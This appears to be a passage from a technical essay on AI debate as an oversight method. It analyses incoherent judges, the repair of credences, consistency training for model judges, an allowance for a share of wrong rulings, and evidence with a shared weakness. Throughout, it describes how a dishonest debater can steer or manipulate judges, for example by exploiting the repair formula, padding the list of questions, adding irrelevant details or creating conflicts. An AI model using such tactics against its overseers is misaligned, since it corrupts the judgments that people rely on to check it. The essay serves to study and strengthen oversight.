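This exposes inconsistent debaters, not an inconsistent judge. If every copy of a dishonest Bob says that the change breaks billing, Alice has no contradiction to quote, and Q's conflict between X and Y2 remains.

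A model judge can be copied too. One copy would assign 0.7 to X and another 0.4 to Y2, which reveals the conflict but not which number to change.

The 2019 rules let a debater ask copies of the opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater's copies each have a 5% chance of giving a careless answer, the opponent has a 40% chance of finding at least one in ten tries. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer but would take more of the judge's time.

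### Repairing the judge's credences

A protocol can correct the judge's numbers instead of restricting the debaters. The judge states credences in X, Y1 and Y2 before anyone knows the branch, and a computer replaces them with the nearest coherent set. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi called this idea the *coherent approximation principle*. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues adopt it in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, where they measure nearness by adding up the squared changes.

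Judge Q breaks only one rule, that X can't be more probable than Y2. The repair leaves Y1 at 0.9 and moves the other two credences to a shared value *v* that minimises

(*v* − 0.4)² + (0.7 − *v*)².

The minimum is at the midpoint, 0.55. P's credences violate the lower bound on X. That bound involves all three numbers equally, so each moves by 0.1.

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original credences in Y1, Y2 and X | 0.80, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.70 |
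| Repaired credences | 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Verdicts after repair | Accept, accept, reject | Accept all three |

Repair stops Bob from steering Q, since Alice now wins on every branch. It doesn't ensure a correct verdict, because she would also win if the change did break the billing service but Bob's evidence hadn't convinced Q. As shown earlier, P still accepts the parts and rejects the whole. A designer can prevent this by always basing the verdict on the repaired credence in X. Bob then wins before P on every branch.

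It is difficult to make the argument at the leaf then affect that credence properly. Suppose Bob contests Y2 and shows Q the billing code, and c(Y2) falls to 0.02. If Q's earlier 0.7 for X is still on record, the repair moves both credences to 0.36, so the old opinion partly cancels nearly conclusive evidence. The designer could hold the credence in the contested subclaim fixed and adjust the others, but then the debaters can again influence who wins by choosing which subclaim to contest. If neither side has anything new to show, holding Y2 at 0.4 brings X down to 0.4 and Bob wins, while holding Y1 at 0.9 leaves X at 0.55 and Alice wins.

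Asking the judge for all three credences again after the argument avoids using old opinions but takes more questions. In a binary tree with five levels of splits, a debate that repairs every split along its path needs credences in 11 claims, compared with one ruling at a leaf. Repairing the whole tree needs credences in 63 claims.

The repair's result also depends on which questions are on the list. If the list includes a restatement of Y2, and Q gives it 0.4 as well, the shared value falls from 0.55 to 0.50, and Q no longer accepts X. Adding a restatement of X instead would raise the shared value to 0.60. Debaters who can add questions to the list could therefore change the outcome without giving the judge any evidence.

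### Whether repair improves accuracy

Predd and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, which compares each credence with the truth. They prove that each step of their repair lowers the total score or leaves it unchanged, whatever turns out to be true. The set of coherent credences is convex and contains every possible pattern of truths. Moving an outside point to the nearest point in a convex set never takes it further from any point in the set. For example, if both subclaims are true, P's total error falls from 0.57 to 0.54. The guarantee covers only the total. In this case, P's credences in Y1 and Y2 become less accurate, but the credence in X improves enough to lower the total error.

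Finding the nearest coherent set is computationally hard in general. Predd and colleagues therefore group each compound event with its parts, repair these small groups one at a time, and repeat. In all their tests, the answers stabilized within ten passes. Combining 1,598 forecasts about shares took about ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, compared with hours for an earlier method. Repairing small groups doesn't always guarantee global consistency, but it does for a tree of claims in which no claim recurs, as in the earlier result about trees.

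Their data came from five groups of people, each of whom gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 compound ones. The table shows the results of repairing each person's forecasts separately. The gap is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't, so a larger gap is better.

| Forecasts | People | Brier score, before and after | Gap, before and after |
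|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309, 0.273 | 0.064, 0.109 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243, 0.220 | 0.153, 0.172 |
| Basketball game 1 | 29 | 0.239, 0.205 | 0.140, 0.186 |
| Basketball game 2 | 36 | 0.228, 0.207 | 0.141, 0.169 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318, 0.257 | 0.129, 0.210 |

The theorem implied that the Brier scores wouldn't get worse, so the size of the improvement, 9% to 19%, is more informative than its direction. The wider gaps are better evidence, because the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Even after the repair, two of the groups still did worse than someone who answered 0.5 to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

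Predd and colleagues designed their method mainly to combine the forecasts of a whole panel. When they repaired each group's pooled forecasts, the Brier scores fell further, to between 0.188 and 0.245, although in four of the five groups the gap was smaller than after repairing each person separately. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* lets people choose which events to assess, which would suit a debate that sends different leaves to different judges. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* gives more weight to judges who seem more credible. The weighted method was significantly more accurate than the unweighted one on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people.

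*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* uses extra questions to adjust each forecaster's answers and to decide how much weight each forecaster gets. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. The method also helps with forecasters who say 0.5 when they mean "I don't know". In a debate, 0.5 is exactly the cut-off, so if a judge gives 0.9 to Y1, 0.7 to X and an uninformed 0.5 to Y2, repair raises Y2 to 0.6 and the judge accepts it.

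*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that repair always improved accuracy in its experiment, but the benefit of weighting people by their coherence varied. Weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. A judge's consistency about software may therefore be weak evidence of the same judge's reliability on chemistry.

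In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire for measuring coherence and found that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. A debate project could use the questionnaire to select judges. Barnes and Christiano already screened their judges, who had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. The judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. Adding a coherence test might exclude people like P and Q, but it might also exclude some people who are inconsistent only on the test.

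These studies repaired forecasts that nobody was trying to manipulate. A debater who knows the repair formula can try to manipulate its result. For example, a pleasant story about the engineer could persuade Q to raise X to 0.9, which would raise the repaired credence in Y2 to 0.65.

### Repairing and training model judges

A language model's inconsistent answers are easier to repair than a person's, because asking the model extra questions takes no human time. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) reports that Paleka and colleagues, who scored models' inconsistency by how much a trader could profit from it, also introduced a way to repair forecasts while a model is answering.

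A conflict between the judge's credences can also serve as a warning. In Potash's tests, persistent inconsistency on an item was a sign that the model was wrong about it. A protocol could withhold a verdict on X when the credences conflict by more than, say, 0.1, and send the case to an expert. Both P and Q would trigger this rule. The rule would have to be neutral between the debaters, though, because if a withheld verdict delays the deployment, Bob gets what he wants by creating a conflict.

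Training might make a model judge consistent in the first place. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the same kind of guaranteed trading profit to score models' forecasts about share returns. A developer could apply this score to questions without known answers. Andrews and Sarkar also discuss training strategies that may improve coherence, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a limit on Dutch books as a training objective.

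A penalty of this kind would push Judge Q to change its credences, but not toward the truth. Q could avoid the penalty by giving 0.4 to both X and Y2, or 0.7 to both. A judge who gives every simple claim 0.5 and every conjunction of two claims 0.25 is coherent but gives the developer no information about which claims are true. Developers therefore need to combine consistency training with training on claims whose truth is known.

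Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details in a question can increase incoherence tenfold or more. Debaters write most of what the judge reads, so they can add such details. A judge model trained to be consistent on short, bare questions might still contradict itself after several pages of argument, and the debaters would be rewarded for finding the details that cause this.

### Allowing for a limited number of wrong rulings

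In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving accepts that some human rulings are wrong and that nobody knows which. He proposes assuming only that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. The debate should then be safe for every oracle within that bound.

The protocol lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the human's answer with his own. When Alice's false claim depends on mistaken rulings, an honest Bob can correct them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any ε fraction of the rulings.

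The rule helps an honest Bob with both judges. Suppose the change breaks billing but P accepts Y2. Without the rule, Bob loses whichever subclaim he contests, but with it he can replace P's ruling on Y2 and win. If the only fault is a discount error that makes Y1 false, Bob can replace Q's ruling on Y1 instead of winning with a false attack on Y2.

A dishonest Bob has the same power, so true claims become harder to defend. Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, which lets Bob replace ten rulings. If Alice's argument needs all its claims to be true, he can defeat it by replacing one ruling. Her argument needs spare support, such as a majority vote over 21 pieces of evidence that all agree with her. Bob can then reverse the rulings on ten of them and still lose by 11 to 10.

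Wei Dai gave a more pessimistic case in a comment. In it, an oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually stops takes the human's place, and the debate is about one program. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny share of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob could replace all the relevant ones. Dai asked whether Bob chooses which answers to replace after seeing the question. In the version of the protocol that Irving describes, a copy of Bob, saved after the question is posed, decides which answers to reject.

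Debaters in training will steer toward unusual questions if that helps them win, so a judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions may be wrong on most of the ones that reach a leaf. A debater who looks for conflicts like Q's would have this effect. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but it remains an assumption that the judge gets few of them wrong. He also doesn't know how well the approach works for debaters with limited computing power, because the saved copy would have to plan many of its rejections in advance.

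Dai also asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. His respondent suggested two methods. Where μ is known, researchers could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and count how often the ordinary rulings differ from theirs. Or they could raise ε until the method stops making useful progress on its task, then lower it a little. The respondent conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", and it sets ε by how high it can go while the method stays useful, not by how often people are wrong.

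Inconsistent rulings can help estimate a judge's error rate because they set a lower bound on it. A judge who accepts Y1 and Y2 but rejects X must be wrong at least once. If this happens in 12 of 100 deployments, at least 12 of the 300 rulings are wrong, and an ε below 4% would be too low for those questions. Consistent rulings don't set an upper bound, since a judge who rejects X, Y1 and Y2 when all three are true is consistent but wrong every time.

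### Evidence with a shared weakness

Accurate rulings at the leaves can still lead to a badly wrong conclusion if the evidence shares a weakness. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. They are concerned with assessing whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Ten research papers might each suggest that it isn't, but if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory can undermine all ten.

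The deployment example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the change is as likely to be faulty as safe, and ten tests all pass. A safe change always passes, and a faulty one passes each test with probability 0.2. If the tests are independent, the probability of a fault after ten passes is about one in ten million. If there is also a 10% chance that the test environment differs from production in a way that hides the fault from every test, the probability rises to about one in eleven. A judge who correctly accepts "the test passed" ten times has no reason to notice the difference between these two cases.

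Incoherence is a separate fault, because no relationship between the subclaims can justify P's 0.3 for X. Repairing the credences doesn't reveal the true relationship either. P's repaired 0.4 is the lowest value that two credences of 0.7 allow, which would mean the subclaims are never both false. Q's repaired credences for X and Y2 are equal, which would mean a change that breaks no other service always behaves as specified. Neither judge stated these assumptions. The formula adds them because the nearest coherent set is always at the edge of what coherence permits.

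Prover-estimator debate asks the estimator for a joint distribution within each split, but a weakness shared by distant branches could still go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that checking pairs of evidence isn't enough, because several pieces can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are correlated. They suggest that *Bayesian belief networks*, diagrams that show which uncertainties depend on which, may help. They also suggest testing AI agents on sets of correlated events, and having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. Condensing the evidence leaves fewer correlations to model but requires trusting the agent that does it. The argument is theoretical, and its force depends on how much evidence a conclusion needs, since correlation isn't an issue when a single experiment is decisive.

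### Protections and the faults they address

| Protection | Fault it addresses | Effect with Judge P | Effect with Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random branch choice | A debater picks the favourable subclaim | None | Coin flip |
| Recursion payments | Endless returns to one question | Alice pays and wins on a subclaim | Coin flip |
| Conditional answers | Claims that can't both be true look independent | Implied credence in X is 0.64 | Depends on the order of questions |
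| Proper scoring rules | Debaters exaggerate probabilities | Rewards predicting P | Rewards predicting Q |
| Meta-debate | True parts give a misleading whole | None if P accepts the agreed link | None, because Bob contests Y2 |
| Cross-examination | Debaters change their story | None | None |
| Repair of credences | Credences conflict within a split | Coherent, but still rejects only X | Accepts all three claims |
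| Consistency training | A model judge has stable conflicts | Either side of the conflict may change | Either side of the conflict may change |
| Replacing a share ε of rulings | The judge makes a limited number of errors | Honest Bob can correct Y2 | Honest Bob can correct Y1 |
| Belief networks | Evidence shares a weakness | Can't justify 0.3 for X | Can't justify 0.7 for X |
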